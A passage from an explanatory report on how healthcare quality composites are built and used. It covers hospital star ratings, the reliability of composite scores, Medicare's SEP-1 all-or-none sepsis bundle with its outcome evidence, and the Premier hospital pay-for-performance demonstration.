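| Score each measure against fixed standards instead of the average hospital | 15.4 | 55.4% |
| Regroup the measures by how they correlate | 6.6 | 31.9% |
| Give the five domains equal weights | 2.6 | 24.5% |

The largest effect came from how each measure was scored before any weighting. CMS gives each hospital a z score on each measure. For example, the average hospital's typical emergency department visit lasts 151 minutes, which earns a z score of zero. Barclay and colleagues instead used a fixed standard that gave full marks for anything under 120 minutes and almost none above 600, so 151 minutes earned 99 points out of 100. When all hospitals are fast enough, being faster than its peers still raises a hospital's z score but adds almost nothing to its score under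 the fixed standard.

Equal weights barely changed the order of the hospitals but gave a quarter of them a different rating. Barclay and colleagues cite this as evidence that categories are sensitive to small changes in the scores. In their detailed figures, about 800 hospitals gained a star and only about 20 lost one, which could not happen if hospitals had only traded places. The new weights must also have moved the lines between categories, so that hospitals gained a star without overtaking others.

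Varying all three parts of the method together in 10,000 simulations changed the ratings of 52 percent of hospitals on average, and 39 percent of five-star hospitals lost their fifth star. Larger changes were much rarer, and 79 percent of hospitals with four or five stars kept four or five. A patient can therefore put some trust in the difference between five stars and two, but very little in the difference between five and four.

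Chance also affects ratings when the method stays fixed. Shwartz and colleagues sorted 112 nursing homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs into star categories and estimated how likely each was to belong in its category. Four of the five lowest-scoring four-star homes had a more than 40 percent chance of belonging in a lower category, and four of the five highest-scoring three-star homes had a more than 39 percent chance of belonging in a higher one. Cut-offs also matter earlier in the scoring, when they are applied to single measures. Jacobs and colleagues found that when stars depend on how many measures exceed a threshold, the ranking is particularly sensitive to where the thresholds are set.

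Using the same nursing homes and 28 measures, Shwartz and colleagues calculated how a payer would divide a fixed pool of bonus money based on a composite of the measures or a separate bonus for each one. Of the 23 homes with the largest bonuses under the composite, only three were also in the top 23 under separate bonuses, and 13 were below the median. The largest share of the pool that any home received was 4.3 percent under the composite and 1.7 percent under separate bonuses.

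They suspect that composites favor providers that do reasonably well on most measures without excelling on many. Data on 577 hospitals fit this explanation. The researchers sorted the hospitals into fifths on each of five measures (processes of care, readmissions, deaths, efficiency and patient satisfaction) and added up each hospital's positions. Many hospitals in the top 5 percent overall were in the top fifth on only two of the five measures. A payer might want to reward such consistency, but the public could easily take a high rating to mean excellence on every measure.

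### When a composite is more reliable than its parts

One argument for composites is that they draw on more data than any single measure. In a study of 455 Dutch family practices by van Doorn-Klomberg and colleagues, which Shwartz and colleagues summarize, a practice needed about 100 patients for a result accurate to within 10 percentage points on most single measures, but far fewer for an average of several measures.

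Accuracy of this kind, which statisticians call precision, differs from reliability. A score is reliable if real differences between providers are large compared with chance variation, and a composite can reduce both. Suppose that K measures each have real differences between hospitals with a variance of 1 and chance variation with a variance of e, independent from one measure to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between hospitals' real performance on any two of the measures. The average of the K measures then has a real variance of (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K and a chance variance of e ÷ K, so its reliability is

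(1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ + e).

If ρ is zero, this equals 1 ÷ (1 + e), the reliability of a single measure, no matter how many measures are averaged. Averaging reduces the chance variation, but it also moves hospitals that are good at one thing and bad at another toward the middle, so the real differences shrink by the same proportion. The table gives the result when each measure alone has a reliability of 0.50.

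| Correlation between measures | Average of 3 measures | Average of 10 measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators*, found the same dependence on correlation in simulations of a different kind of composite. They combined three events that affected 5, 10 and 25 percent of patients, such as death, readmission and a long hospital stay, into a five-level severity scale. Each simulation had 100 hospitals with 500 or 1,000 patients per hospital. When hospitals' rates of the three events were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, at least one event was always as reliable a measure as the composite, or more so. The composite was more reliable than all three events in half of the scenarios with a correlation of 0.25, and in every scenario with a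 correlation of 0.50 or higher. When the three events were equally common, the correlation had to reach 0.75 before the composite was more reliable in every scenario.

Austin and colleagues therefore recommend combining indicators to improve reliability only if they reflect the same concept of quality. Measures from different areas of care usually correlate weakly, so the more aspects of care a composite covers, the less each one adds to the reliability of its ranking. A payer may still have good reason to include many aspects, since a hospital's infection rate matters whether or not it predicts the quality of its discharge advice.

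Studies of individual physicians fit this account fairly well. Shwartz and colleagues describe one by Scholle and colleagues, who examined 27 measures of preventive, chronic and acute care in nine US health plans and required a reliability of at least 0.70. The best single measure, screening for colorectal cancer, met that standard for 8 percent of physicians, and a composite of all the measures met it for only 15 to 20 percent. Kaplan and colleagues had better results with diabetes care alone. Their composite of nine measures had a reliability above 0.80 for 210 physicians with an average of 36 patients each.

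A composite works best when its builders choose the weights to predict one result. To predict deaths after aortic valve replacement, Staiger and colleagues combined each hospital's own death rate with its complications, its results in seven other operations and characteristics such as the number of operations it performed. They also pulled the figures for small hospitals toward the average, since a few deaths there could be due to chance. This composite explained 70 percent of the variation in the next year's death rates, compared with 32 percent for a similar estimate based on the death rate alone. But it predicts deaths after only one operation and doesn't measure a hospital's overall quality.

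### Which ranking is right

When two rules disagree about a hospital, researchers often look at patients' outcomes, because the records alone aren't enough to determine which rule is right. Eapen and colleagues found that hospitals with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths within 30 days, with a correlation of −0.25 for opportunity scoring and −0.24 for all-or-none scoring. Either score accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in death rates between hospitals, and neither correlated with readmissions.

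Kara and colleagues summarize a similar result from Kolfschoten and colleagues' study of colon and rectal cancer. Hospitals' scores were associated with complication rates under all five rules that Reeves and colleagues compared. But for individual patients, almost none of the scores were associated with outcomes, probably because a patient's own health matters more than one missed step. Outcomes therefore give little reason to prefer one of these rules over another. The evidence for scoring different kinds of care separately is somewhat better. Shwartz and colleagues describe a study in which Glickman and colleagues divided heart care at 4,226 hospitals into drug treatment and patient counseling. Separate scores for the two predicted the next year's deaths from heart attacks better than a single opportunity score did.

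None of these comparisons can show how providers would respond to a rule. The hospitals in Eapen and colleagues' study were not choosing which patients' care to improve in order to raise their scores. If a payer adopted all-or-none scoring, some hospitals might concentrate on patients whose care was nearly complete, and the ranks under the two rules could diverge, even though they correlated at 0.93 in the original records. Two rules that rank hospitals differently might also lead them all to adopt the same checklist, with the same effect on patients. To learn how providers respond, researchers have to observe those whose reputation or income already depends on the score.

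## All-or-none bundles in use

Medicare applies all-or-none scoring nationwide to the treatment of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, report more than 1.7 million US cases and 350,000 deaths a year. In October 2015, CMS began requiring hospitals to report SEP-1, a measure of how often they complete a bundle (a set of steps that staff should carry out together).

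### Up to seven steps

*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) describes the SEP-1 requirements. Several of the requirements mention lactate, which builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Step | Deadline | Patients it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | 3 hours | All |
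| Take blood cultures | 3 hours | All |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | 3 hours | All |
| Give 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight | 3 hours | Low blood pressure, or lactate of 4.0 or more |
| Measure lactate again | 6 hours | First lactate above 2.0 |
| Give vasopressors | 6 hours | Septic shock, if blood pressure stays low |
| Record a second examination of fluid status or circulation | 6 hours | Septic shock |

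A hospital employee called an abstractor reads the patient's record and decides whether the case passes. If a patient gets antibiotics within 20 minutes but the second lactate test comes half an hour late, the case fails, just as it would if the patient had received no treatment. The abstractor may stop reading at the first miss, so the official data may not show what else the patient received.

The number of steps ranges from three to seven, and the sickest patients need the most. If staff complete each step on time for 95 percent of patients, and misses are independent, 86 percent of patients with three steps will pass but only 70 percent of those with seven. Patients in septic shock would therefore fail more often even if staff treated everyone with equal care.

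### When the clock starts

The deadlines run from a moment called time zero. As Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates*, explain, three things must appear in the record within six hours of one another:

- a note that a clinician suspects or has confirmed an infection
- at least two signs of inflammation, such as a temperature above 38.3°C or a pulse above 90
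- at least one sign of organ trouble, such as a systolic blood pressure under 90 or a lactate above 2.0

Time zero is when the last of the three appears. A clinician's note of severe sepsis or septic shock also starts the clock.

Suppose a patient reaches the emergency department at 1:00 with a fever and a fast pulse. A blood test at 2:00 shows kidney trouble, and at 3:30 a doctor writes that the patient may have pneumonia. Under Medicare's definition, time zero is 3:30, and the antibiotics are due by 6:30. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international guidelines, starts the clock at triage for patients who arrive with sepsis, according to CHA's *Identifying Time Zero* (2019). A three-hour limit would then end at about 4:00. Medicare's definition is fairer to staff who could not have recognized the sepsis on arrival, but the result can then depend on when someone recorded the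 suspected infection.

Rhee, Brown and colleagues tested how consistently people apply the definition, using 80 cases from three hospitals. The hospital's official abstractor and two clinicians judged each case separately. All three agreed on time zero to within a minute in 29 cases (36 percent), and to within three hours in 54. When they disagreed, the median gap between clinician and abstractor was 40 minutes, but the longest was more than 11 days.

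The official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases. The strictest clinician at each hospital passed nine in total, and the most lenient passed 15. The clinicians had only an hour's training, which may explain part of the difference, but they also disagreed with each other about time zero in more than half of the cases. A mistake about time zero moves all the deadlines, so a case can fail because of one misread note even if staff did everything promptly.

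Experts also disagree about which patients have sepsis. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave written cases to intensive care specialists and found poor agreement, even among those who felt confident about the definitions.

### Why harder cases fail

In many studies, patients whose care passes SEP-1 die less often. *Compliance with the national SEP-1 quality measure* (Rhee, Filbin and colleagues, 2018) examined 851 cases at seven hospitals, and 281 of the cases passed. Eleven percent of the patients whose care passed died in the hospital, compared with 18 percent of those whose care failed. But this difference could arise even if the bundle saved no one, because the patients who are hardest to treat on time may also be the most likely to die.

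Rhee, Train and colleagues tested this explanation on 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Clinicians read each record for details that hospital databases seldom contain, such as whether the patient was confused on arrival. The researchers compared the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) between patients whose care passed and patients whose care failed. An odds ratio below 1 means patients whose care passed died less often. Each row of the table adds more information about the patients to the statistical model.

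| Information in the model | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None about the patient | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and background | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Source of infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Signs of a complex case | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

(The raw counts, 40 deaths among 335 passes and 41 among 255 failures, give an odds ratio of 0.71. The published 0.60 probably already allows for differences between the four hospitals.)

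Signs of a complex case help explain the change. Among patients whose care failed, 53 percent reported no fever or chills, compared with 36 percent of those whose care passed. They were also more often confused, and 22 percent needed a bedside procedure such as a breathing tube, compared with 12 percent. A doctor takes longer to suspect infection in a confused patient without a fever, and a team inserting a breathing tube has less time for the other steps. These patients are also in more danger to begin with.

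The study leaves open whether the bundle helps, because the last confidence interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Some of the adjustment may also go too far. If slow treatment makes a patient worse and the patient then needs a breathing tube, adjusting for the tube hides part of the harm from the delay. Among the 214 patients with septic shock, the adjustment made almost no difference. Their odds ratio was 0.52 before and 0.53 after, although the group was too small to rule out chance.

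Confounding can also make the bundle look harmful. Ford and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues of 977 patients whose sepsis had caused low blood pressure. Of those who received the full three-hour bundle, 36 percent died, compared with 25 percent of the others, perhaps because staff acted fastest for the patients who looked sickest. Adjusting for severity and other factors moved the odds ratio for death from 1.61 to 0.72, though the interval around the adjusted ratio included 1.

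All-or-none scoring also complicates these comparisons because cases can fail for very different reasons. Of the 255 failures in the 2025 study, 79 were due to insufficient fluid, 50 to a missing second lactate test and only 42 to late antibiotics, even though timely antibiotics are the step with the best evidence. Reviewers recorded only the first failure, so some of the other patients may have had late antibiotics too.

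Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues (2020), in *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality*, found that completing the whole bundle made no detectable difference to patients' outcomes. Among patients who arrived with sepsis, however, several individual steps were associated with fewer deaths or fewer days on vasopressors. Among those who developed it on a hospital ward, only broad-spectrum antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths. Scoring each step separately would have preserved this information.

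### The defenders' evidence

The best evidence for SEP-1 comes from a study by Townsend and colleagues (2022) of 245,740 Medicare patients. They matched patients whose care passed with similar patients whose care failed, and found that 30-day mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower in the group that passed. With stricter matching, the difference was 4.1 points. If the bundle caused half of that difference, it would save many thousands of lives a year.

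Ford and colleagues call this the most compelling study in favor of the measure, but they doubt that the matching worked. Even after matching, patients whose care failed the measure were much more likely to have septic shock. Among patients with septic shock, 38 percent of those who received the full six-hour bundle died, compared with 35 percent of those who did not.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about vague symptoms. Townsend and colleagues argue that a study need not adjust for them, because the clock starts only after a doctor has recorded a suspicion of infection. Ford and colleagues reply that abstractors often disagree about when that happened. A possibly stronger reply is that a doctor can record a possible infection while thinking something else is more likely. In Rhee, Train and colleagues' study, this was more common among the failures (17 percent against 10 percent).

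Supporters also argue that delay is harmful. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* cites research in which each extra hour to complete a sepsis bundle was associated with a 4 percent increase in hospital deaths, after adjustment for risk. Ford and colleagues note that a New York study of this kind excluded patients who never completed the bundle, so it could not compare them with patients who did.

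Ford and colleagues reviewed 17 observational studies and rated none as having a low risk of bias. Twelve of the studies compared patients whose care passed with patients whose care failed, and five of those found a significant benefit in at least one group. The remaining five studies compared deaths before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1, and only one found an improvement.

### Deaths before and after 2015

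Comparing periods avoids much of the confounding between patients, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes little from one year to the next. But hospitals under pressure to improve sepsis care look harder for sepsis and find milder cases, so the death rate among recorded cases falls even if treatment does not improve.

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, avoided this by using fixed signs in the electronic record, such as an order for a blood culture combined with low blood pressure, to identify patients instead of relying on hospitals' diagnoses. They found 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals from late 2013 to the end of 2017.

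The share of patients who had a lactate test rose from 55 percent in the first quarter of the study to 77 percent in the last. The share who died in the hospital or left for hospice care was 20.3 percent before SEP-1 and 20.4 percent after it, and adjusting for the patients' condition did not reveal an improvement. Counting only hospital deaths could have suggested progress, because they fell from 14.0 to 13.2 percent while discharges to hospice rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percent.

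The evidence that SEP-1 caused the extra lactate tests is weaker than the raw figures suggest, since testing was already increasing. The researchers found a significant jump when SEP-1 began only after they changed their model to assume that testing kept rising at the same rate. But a study of 11 hospitals in the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center system also suggests that SEP-1 increased testing. After two years of SEP-1, the rate of lactate testing within three hours was about 24 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. The rate of giving antibiotics on time was about 5 points higher, and the rate of giving the full dose of fluid was about 3 points higher. The death rate was within 0.1 points of the expected rate.

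Hospitals thus made the largest change to a step that is easy to automate. A computer alert or a standard set of orders can add a lactate test for every patient with suspected sepsis. Giving a patient the right antibiotic quickly is harder, because a doctor, a pharmacy and a nurse must act in turn. A lactate test does not treat anything, and Rhee, Yu and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which guiding treatment by lactate saved no more lives than guiding it by bedside examination of the patient's circulation.

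New York State has a better record with a similar bundle. Its rules, known as Rory's Regulations, also required each hospital to adopt a treatment protocol, and the state ran education campaigns and published death rates alongside compliance. Several analyses found that deaths from sepsis fell, including when compared with similar states. Rhee, Yu and colleagues suggest that the wider program may explain the better results, but they note that New York hospitals reported many more cases after the rules began, some of them probably mild.

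### From reporting to payment

In these years a hospital had to report its SEP-1 results to receive its full annual payment increase, but a low score did not reduce its income. In 2023 CMS announced that it would add SEP-1 to the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which redistributes money among hospitals based on their performance. The change took effect in fiscal year 2026 (beginning October 2025). *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, June 2026) describes SEP-1 as a recent addition to the program with direct financial consequences.

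For fiscal year 2027, the program will redistribute 2 percent of basic Medicare payments, about $1.9 billion, among 2,448 hospitals, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of hospital finance managers. SEP-1 is one of several measures in the program, so only part of that sum depends on it.

The Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional organizations have asked CMS to retire SEP-1 and measure outcomes instead. CMS is moving partly in that direction. From fiscal year 2030, it will include sepsis in a separate program that penalizes hospitals when too many patients return after discharge.

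### What hospitals have done to pass

Boussina and colleagues ran a randomized trial that shows how a hospital can raise its score quickly. They divided 66 emergency physicians in San Diego into two groups. A language model checked each sepsis case against SEP-1 when the patient left the hospital. Physicians in one group then received an email explaining any failure and how to improve their care or documentation. The other group received feedback only on the small sample of cases the hospital reported to CMS, typically three to four months later.

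Early feedback raised the share of cases that passed to 82.9 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in the other group. Nearly all of the difference came from the fluid requirement, which 1.7 percent of cases failed with early feedback and 13.2 percent failed in the other group. A physician can meet this requirement by giving the full amount of fluid, or by giving less and recording a reason, such as heart failure. The share of patients who received the full amount was somewhat, but not significantly, higher with early feedback. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from better notes rather than different treatment. They found no significant difference in deaths, although the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

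These notes may be legitimate. Too much fluid can harm a patient with heart failure, and a doctor who explains a smaller dose may have given the right treatment. In that case, the previous score was too low and the new one is more accurate. But a payer can't tell from either score whether patients are now receiving better care.

The evidence on whether SEP-1 increased antibiotic use is mixed. ContagionLive's *CMS Performance Measure on Sepsis Could Contribute to Overuse of Broad-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2020) reports on a study that linked SEP-1 to greater use of these drugs. The Pittsburgh hospitals also had a small increase. Across the 114 hospitals in the 2021 study, the share of patients given one group of powerful antibiotics rose from 28 to 40 percent, but it had been rising before SEP-1 and did not rise faster afterwards.

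These figures don't measure how many of the extra antibiotics went to patients without a bacterial infection. The measure's design gives reason for concern, as did an earlier Medicare target for antibiotic timing in pneumonia. SEP-1 penalizes late treatment but not unnecessary treatment. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a patient has sepsis. If the doctor waits for more tests and the patient has it, the case may fail. If the doctor gives antibiotics at once and the patient turns out to have something else, the hospital probably won't record a sepsis diagnosis, so the case won't enter the sample.

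### Responses that remain predictions

All-or-none scoring might also lead staff to give up on a case. Once they miss a deadline, nothing they do can make the case pass, so a hospital that cared only about its score would move on to other patients. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in sepsis care. The official data are not enough to tell, because they may leave out every step after the first miss. Researchers would need to read the full records and compare the later care of patients who did and did not miss an early step, adjusting for how sick the patients were.

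The incentive to give up is probably weak for nurses and doctors. CMS requires each hospital to report only about 20 cases a month, long after the patients have left, so clinicians seldom know whether a particular case will count. They also have strong reasons to keep treating a patient who might die. Managers who decide where to spend money on improvement are more likely to respond to the score, perhaps by favoring patients whose care is nearly complete.

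A doctor could also gain time by waiting to write down a suspicion of infection, since that note can start the clock. The study of 80 cases shows that reviewers disagree about time zero but offers no evidence that doctors manipulate it. Hospitals could raise their pass rates by diagnosing sepsis in more patients with mild illness, who need fewer steps. New York's increase in reported cases could reflect this or an honest effort to find sepsis earlier.

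### Diabetes in Minnesota and hip fractures in England

Other all-or-none measures avoid some of these difficulties. Clinics in Minnesota report Optimal Diabetes Care, the composite of four or five criteria, and the nonprofit MN Community Measurement publishes the results. For blood sugar and blood pressure, the measure uses the patient's most recent reading in the year. A clinic whose patient has high blood pressure in March can still succeed by December, whereas a missed deadline in SEP-1 is final. The clinic therefore has a reason to keep trying to lower the patient's blood pressure, at least if the other criteria are within reach.

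Scores on Minnesota's measure also depend heavily on where a single cut-off is set. The measure originally required an A1C below 7 percent, then relaxed the limit to 8 percent after a large trial found more deaths among patients whose doctors lowered their blood sugar aggressively. Patients between the two limits who met every other criterion then counted as successes, with no change in their care. Comparing clinics' scores from before and after the change therefore reveals little about whether care improved.

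Since 2010, England's National Health Service has paid hospitals extra for a hip fracture patient only if the patient's care meets every criterion in its best practice tariff, including surgery within 36 hours and an assessment by a specialist in the care of older people. *Pay for performance and hip fracture outcomes* (Metcalfe, Zogg and colleagues, 2019) compared England with Scotland, which had no such payment. After the tariff began, deaths within 30 days and within a year fell further in England.

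The comparison cannot separate the effect of the all-or-none rule from that of the extra money, the choice of criteria or England's national audit of hip fractures, which began before the tariff. But hip fracture suits a bundle better than sepsis does. Most patients need the same operation and follow-up. To meet the criteria, a hospital has to reorganize its operating schedule and staff, which is the kind of change Nolan and Berwick hoped all-or-none scoring would encourage. An X-ray usually shows whether the hip is broken, so hospitals have less reason to argue about which patients count.

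## Opportunity scoring in hospital payment

In October 2003, twelve years before SEP-1, Medicare began an experiment in paying hospitals according to opportunity scores. The experiment, called the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, ran until September 2009. Premier, Inc., which sells purchasing and data services to hospitals, already collected quality data from its customers. Of the 414 eligible hospitals, 267 joined, according to Werner, Kolstad and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals*. They competed in five areas of care, each with its own composite: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement.

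### How Medicare built the score

CMS (2004) illustrates the calculation with figures for heart attack care at one hospital. An ACE inhibitor is a drug that reduces the heart's workload, and angioplasty opens a blocked artery with a balloon.

| Criterion | Eligible patients | Met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin on arrival | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Aspirin at discharge | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Beta-blocker on arrival | 61 | 59 | 2 |
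| Beta-blocker at discharge | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor for a weakened heart | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| Advice to stop smoking | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| Clot-dissolving drug within 30 minutes | 48 | 35 | 13 |
| Angioplasty within 120 minutes | 31 | 27 | 4 |
| Total | 438 | 407 | 31 |

The opportunity score is 407 ÷ 438, or 92.9 percent. The composite also included a survival index, the share of patients who survived divided by the share expected to survive given how sick they were. In the example, this is 95.24 ÷ 88.39, or 1.08. Eight of the nine measures were process measures, so the opportunity score had a weight of 0.89 and the survival index 0.11, giving a composite score of 94.5. Outcomes had half the weight in hip and knee replacement but, as the *Sample HQI Composite Quality Score calculation for Premier Memorial Hospital* shows, none in heart failure and pneumonia.

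Each missed opportunity lowers this hospital's composite by 0.20 points, whatever the criterion. Advising one more smoker to quit therefore raises the composite as much as giving one more patient a clot-dissolving drug in time. Preventing a death raises it by about the same amount. If the hospital treated 63 patients, the largest number eligible for any criterion, one fewer death would add 0.20 points.

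In CMS's sample data, a hospital needed 94.26 points for the smaller of two bonuses and 96.58 for the larger. The example hospital qualifies for the smaller bonus and needs to meet 11 more criteria to earn the larger. It could do this by providing the six conversations about smoking, three aspirin prescriptions and two beta-blockers it missed, without speeding up any emergency treatment.

### Who earned the money

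Hospitals in the top tenth on a composite received a bonus of 2 percent of their Medicare payments for that area of care, and hospitals in the next tenth received 1 percent. In the first year, 123 hospitals shared about $8.85 million, an average of $72,000 each. Individual payments ranged from $900 to $847,000, according to CMS's *Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2007). From the third year, hospitals could also lose 1 or 2 percent if they scored below cut-offs based on the lowest scores of the first year. Only nine hospitals lost money that year, a total of $103,922.

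From the fourth year, Medicare also rewarded hospitals that reached the median score from two years earlier, and gave an extra bonus to the most improved of these. By the end of the fifth year, it had paid more than $48 million.

### Better scores, similar death rates

Over three years, the average heart failure composite at the participating hospitals rose from 66.9 to 88.6, and the pneumonia composite rose from 69.8 to 90.1. But US hospitals in general also began to report many of the same measures publicly in 2003, so judging the effect of the bonuses requires a comparison with hospitals that reported without being eligible for them.

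*Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer et al., 2007) compared 207 Premier hospitals with 406 that only reported their performance publicly. Over two years, the Premier hospitals improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more, depending on the composite, after adjustment for starting scores and other characteristics. Among the Premier hospitals, those with the lowest starting scores gained 16.1 points on a composite of ten measures, while those with the highest gained 1.9.

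Estimates for the first three years were similar or smaller. CMS's *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2009) attributes to the program 3.8 of the 21.7 points gained in heart failure, 2.4 of the 20.3 in pneumonia, and 0.7 of the 6.8 in heart attack care. By these estimates, most of the improvement would have happened without the bonuses.

The Premier hospitals' lead was also temporary. Werner and colleagues matched 260 of them with 780 similar hospitals. More than half of the Premier hospitals reached high overall scores early in the program, compared with fewer than a third of the others, but by 2008 the two groups' average scores no longer differed significantly. The bonuses seem to have led the Premier hospitals to improve a few years sooner than the others.

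Jha and colleagues (2012) examined whether fewer patients died at hospitals in the Premier program. According to *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013), the study compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 others, using records of more than six million Medicare patients from 2003 to 2009. At the start, 12.33 percent of patients at Premier hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 12.40 percent elsewhere (Healio, 2012). Both rates then fell by about 0.04 percentage points per quarter. Premier hospitals that started with poor results did not improve more than similar hospitals outside the program.

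The Premier hospitals had volunteered and differed from the others, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Ninety percent of them were private nonprofits, compared with 61 percent of the other hospitals. But the comparison is better evidence than Premier's own estimate, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Hospitals in demonstration project continue to improve patient outcomes*, that improvements at participating hospitals saved 6,500 heart attack patients in five years. Death rates were falling at other hospitals too, and an analysis of participants alone cannot separate the program's effect from that trend.

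An English program had better early results. Advancing Quality began in 2008 at all 24 eligible hospital trusts in the North West and initially paid bonuses of up to 4 percent. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* describes it as an adaptation of the Premier program. Deaths from the conditions it covered fell faster at first in the participating hospitals than in the comparison hospitals, but after 42 months the difference had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.1 percentage points.

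### Why the extra points saved so few lives

The simplest explanation is that the bonuses changed care too little. In one large group of US hospitals treating heart attacks and unstable angina, a composite score 10 points higher was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of dying in the hospital. Even if better processes caused that entire difference and the same relationship held for other conditions, a lead of 2.6 to 4.1 points would lower a 12.3 percent death rate by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Once the other hospitals had caught up, there would be no reason to expect any difference in death rates.

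The bonuses were also small, and outcomes counted for little in the score. Arnold Epstein, one of Jha's coauthors, gave both as reasons for the result in a statement from the Harvard School of Public Health (2012). Extracts from the study in PNHP's *Another P4P dud* show that conditions whose composites included survival did no better than conditions whose composites left it out. Survival had a weight of 0.11 in the heart attack composite, so hospitals had little extra reason to find out why patients were dying.

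Some criteria were only weakly connected with survival. Fonarow and colleagues (2007) followed 5,791 heart failure patients for 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital. None of the five standard performance measures was significantly associated with fewer deaths, and four of those five made up Premier's entire heart failure score. Patients who went home with a beta-blocker died less often, but beta-blockers were not among the measures. A hospital could therefore raise its heart failure score by 20 points without prescribing beta-blockers to more patients, even though that seemed to matter most. The study was observational and the follow-up short, so it does not prove that the four measures were useless.

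Medical evidence can also change after a payer has chosen its criteria. In 2005, COMMIT, a trial of about 46,000 heart attack patients in China, found that starting a beta-blocker early did not reduce overall deaths in the hospital. Early treatment prevented some second heart attacks but caused more cases of shock. In 2006, the Premier program was still scoring hospitals on whether they gave beta-blockers on arrival.

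Better records could also raise a score without any change in treatment, as with the fluid requirement for sepsis. According to *Hospital Performance, the Local Economy, and the Local Workforce*, a hospital could meet many of the criteria with a doctor's order or a note in the chart, including a note explaining why a drug was unsuitable. The comparisons with other hospitals do not remove this problem, because a hospital competing for a bonus has more reason than others to improve its notes.

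### The cheapest points first

CMS's evaluation lists how each criterion changed over the first three years. The table's last column gives the increase as a share of the gap between the starting score and 100 percent.

| Criterion | Start | After about three years | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to stop smoking, heart attack | 80.6% | 99.0% | 95% |
| Advice to stop smoking, heart failure | 60.3% | 97.6% | 94% |
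| Advice to stop smoking, pneumonia | 57.4% | 95.5% | 89% |
| Written discharge instructions, heart failure | 42.3% | 77.4% | 61% |
| Angioplasty within the time limit | 54.0% | 79.6% | 56% |
| First antibiotic within four hours, pneumonia | 64.0% | 81.1% | 47% |
| Clot-dissolving drug within 30 minutes | 33.4% | 39.4% | 9% |

The largest gains came on criteria that one staff member could meet alone. For example, a nurse can advise a patient to stop smoking at any time during the stay and then tick a box. The score for giving a clot-dissolving drug within 30 minutes rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. To meet that criterion, a hospital has to examine the patient, record and read an electrocardiogram, rule out a risk of bleeding and prepare the drug.

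This table covers only the participating hospitals, so it does not show what the bonuses caused. The comparison with other hospitals shows a similar but less clear pattern. Two-thirds of the program's effect on heart failure scores came from discharge instructions, and most of its effect on heart attack scores came from smoking advice and aspirin on arrival. In pneumonia, the effect came mainly from vaccination, blood cultures and faster antibiotics. Giving antibiotics faster is not easy, so the bonuses did not raise scores on only the easiest criteria.

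Discharge instructions had to cover activity, diet, medicines, a follow-up appointment, weight monitoring and what to do if symptoms got worse. A printed sheet with six headings can meet the requirement for every patient. Reading the sheet may help a patient, but the score doesn't depend on whether the patient reads it.

*Accountability Measures* (Chassin and colleagues, 2010) also argued that smoking advice and discharge instructions were poor measures for holding hospitals to account. Mark Chassin was then president of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and had helped develop the measures. Good counseling can help people stop smoking, but a hospital could pass by documenting that staff had made a brief remark or handed over a leaflet. The paper urged payers to keep process measures that had strong evidence and a close connection between the recorded step and the benefit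 to the patient, such as aspirin after a heart attack.

### Four hours to an antibiotic

Early antibiotics save lives in severe pneumonia, and observational studies had found fewer deaths among older patients who received them within hours of arrival. The Premier program gave a hospital credit if a patient with pneumonia received the first antibiotic dose within four hours. But doctors often cannot tell within that time whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, heart failure or bronchitis.

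As with the sepsis bundle, hospitals had a good reason to give antibiotics before confirming the diagnosis. The measure covered only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so a hospital could lose a point for a late dose but not for giving unnecessary antibiotics to a patient with heart failure.

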